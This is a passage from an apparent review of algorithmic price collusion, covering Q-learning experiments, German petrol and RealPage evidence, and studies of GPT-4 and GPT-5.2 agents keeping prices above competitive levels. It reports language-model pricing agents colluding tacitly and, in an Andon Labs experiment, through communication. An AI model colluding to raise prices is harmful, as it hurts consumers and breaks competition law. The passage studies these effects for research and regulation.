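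Such a program keeps a table of estimates of the long-run profit from each price, for every pair of prices the firms could have charged in the last period. After each period, it moves the entry for the price it charged towards the profit it earned plus the discounted value of its best option next period. It usually chooses the price with the highest entry, but sometimes picks one at random, less often as training continues.

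The programs could not communicate, yet their profits rose about 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its price in response, and both gradually returned to their original prices. The researchers interpreted this pattern, which resembles a stick-and-carrot punishment, as a learned scheme of reward and punishment. They reported that about half of the pairs were in Nash equilibrium along the path of normal play, but that subgame-perfect equilibria were rare.

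Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs, then switched learning off to examine the finished strategies. They confirmed the original pattern: prices averaged about 1.78 before the forced cut, and the rival then lowered its price by an average of 0.30, roughly to the competitive level. In 98% of pairs, both programs returned to their earlier behaviour, after an average of 4.7 periods. The forced cut lost money for the program that made it in 92% of pairs.

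But a rival could do much better than this one cut. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best possible response to each program's strategy and found that it raised profits by an average of 17.5%. In all but one of the 1,024 pairs, at least one program could have gained by deviating, so the strategies in those pairs are not Nash equilibria and therefore not subgame perfect. By the one-shot deviation principle, some single-period departure must also be profitable in each of these pairs, perhaps at a different price or in the middle of a price war.

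This is hard to reconcile with the Nash equilibria that Calvano and colleagues found in about half their pairs. The results may differ because Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped training after two million periods, whereas Calvano and colleagues trained their programs until the strategies stopped changing. To check this, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also trained programs under the original rule, but only five pairs.

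They present further evidence that the price war is not really a punishment:

- A forced price *rise* also set off a price war, in 960 of the 1,024 pairs.
- In nine pairs out of ten, the programs ended up with the same prices from any starting point, so they would have returned to them after any disturbance.
- Against an opponent that used grim trigger, the programs undercut it and then put up with permanent punishment.
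- When programs from different pairs met, prices fell from 67% of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels to 13%.

The last result is weaker evidence than it seems. Two firms that use grim trigger but have learned different collusive prices would also start a price war as soon as they met, since each would treat the other's price as a deviation. Penal codes can also punish price rises as well as price cuts, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso acknowledge. The finding that deviations are profitable is much stronger evidence, because a punishment that leaves cheating profitable does not explain why nobody cheats.

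The finding also matters for firms that train a program in advance and then use it without further learning. Such a program will start a price war even at a loss to its owner, so its threat has to deter competitors but, like the threats in the readable programs discussed earlier, doesn't have to be subgame perfect. A competitor who worked out the program's strategy could still profit by undercutting it.

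### Incomplete learning as an alternative

If the punishment doesn't deter undercutting, prices may stay high because the programs never learn that undercutting is profitable. A Q-learning program updates only its estimate for the price it has just charged. If a low price once did badly, perhaps because the rival was also experimenting, the program may avoid that price and never correct the estimate. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) calls collusion "genuine" when it rests on reward and punishment and "spurious" when it rests on this kind of failure to learn.

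Several results point to spurious collusion. According to *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026), Q-learning programs without memory can also keep prices high, although they cannot punish because they don't know what happened in the last period. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that when Asker and colleagues let short-sighted programs update the estimates for all prices at once, including those they had not charged, prices fell to the competitive level. Banchio and Mantegazza's *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) identifies a cause of collusion that is specific to algorithms and requires no punishment. Two programs that learn at the same time can make errors that move together and keep both prices high.

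Calvano and colleagues replied in a later paper that the collusion in their original experiment was genuine. One reason they gave was that it depended on the discount factor. This is a reasonable test, since a threat of future losses should matter less to impatient firms. But a program's discount factor also affects how it learns, so the test cannot fully separate genuine collusion from an effect of the learning process.

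Whether threats are holding prices up affects what regulators should do. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, assume that the programs use one of Abreu's penal codes, and penalise each program for treating a rival differently after a deviation. In the running game, which has two actions, this difference is the distance between p and q from the start of this section. A large enough penalty removes every equilibrium that depends on threats. Their method sharply reduced collusion in simulations, but it also pushes the programs directly towards competitive prices, so its success doesn't show that threats were holding prices up. Making programs explore more thoroughly might be more useful against spurious collusion.

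### Evidence from real markets

The best-known field study, by Assad and colleagues, examines German petrol stations, which gained wide access to pricing algorithms in 2017, according to *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023). In areas with two competing stations, margins rose where both had adopted the algorithms. This is consistent with algorithmic collusion, but we cannot tell from margins alone whether the algorithms punished price cuts or failed to try them.

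The US Justice Department's 2024 lawsuit against RealPage alleges that the company's software helped landlords across the country coordinate rent increases. Many competitors advised by the same supplier may be able to coordinate without any of their programs learning to punish the others.

### Language models that set prices

Q-learning programs need long training and are easy for competitors to exploit, so firms may be reluctant to use them. Language models can set prices without extra training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put language models in the same simulated market. Each model received the last 100 periods of prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for its next decision. The models could communicate only through prices, and their instructions did not mention collusion or retaliation.

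In the main experiment, in December 2023 and January 2024, GPT-4 played 21 games of 300 periods with each of two prompts. The first repeated that the goal was long-run profit, and the second encouraged exploration and pointed out that lower prices usually sell more. Prices were above the competitive level with both prompts, but much higher with the first, which brought profits close to the monopoly level. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues tested the first prompt again with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. Its average price was 1.79, and its profit was 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

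Fish and colleagues looked for punishment by measuring how GPT-4's prices followed its competitor's. With the long-run profit prompt, a competitor's price cut of 0.10 was associated with a cut of about 0.010 by GPT-4 in the next period, and roughly half of each change carried over to the period after that. With the other prompt, the associated cut was only 0.002. Fish and colleagues consider these results consistent with a scheme of reward and punishment.

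If these estimates are right, the punishment is too mild to deter deliberate cheating. Suppose both firms charge 1.80 and one cuts its price to 1.70 for a single period. Its profit rises from about 32.7 to 35.5 in that period. If its competitor then responds as estimated, the firm's losses in all later periods add up to only about 1.1, so undercutting is profitable however patient the firm is. The estimates come from ordinary price movements, though, and GPT-4 might respond more strongly to a sudden cut.

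Fish and colleagues also found that the models' expectations affect their prices. They went back to early points in the games and replaced GPT-4's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised its next price by an average of 0.039, while sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. A model that expects retaliation may therefore keep its price high even if its competitor would hardly retaliate. Such a belief can last because nobody tests it, much like the incomplete learning of Q-learning programs.

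Another result fits the theory poorly. In 2025, Fish and colleagues added an instruction to value earlier profits more than later ones, which should weaken the threat of a price war. The average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685, and the models' notes mentioned price wars more often.

### Forgiveness and talk

Elif Akata and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4, a model from 2023, was unforgiving in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It cooperated with a cooperative partner, but if the partner defected once, it defected in every later round, even though the partner had gone back to cooperating. It became more forgiving when told in the prompt that the other player might make mistakes. Human players also become more forgiving when they know that errors are possible.

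This behaviour is close to grim trigger, but the games lasted ten rounds, so here too only defecting in every round is subgame perfect. The effect of the prompt suggests that GPT-4 had no settled policy on punishment, which would make its behaviour hard for a partner to predict.

Grim trigger is also a threat that players who can talk would want to abandon. The pricing agents had no way to propose an end to a price war. Fish and colleagues mention a 2026 experiment by Andon Labs in which language models had other ways to communicate and used them to collude. To test the renegotiation objection, an experiment would have to let one agent cheat, then compare what happens when the agents can and cannot talk before the punishment begins.
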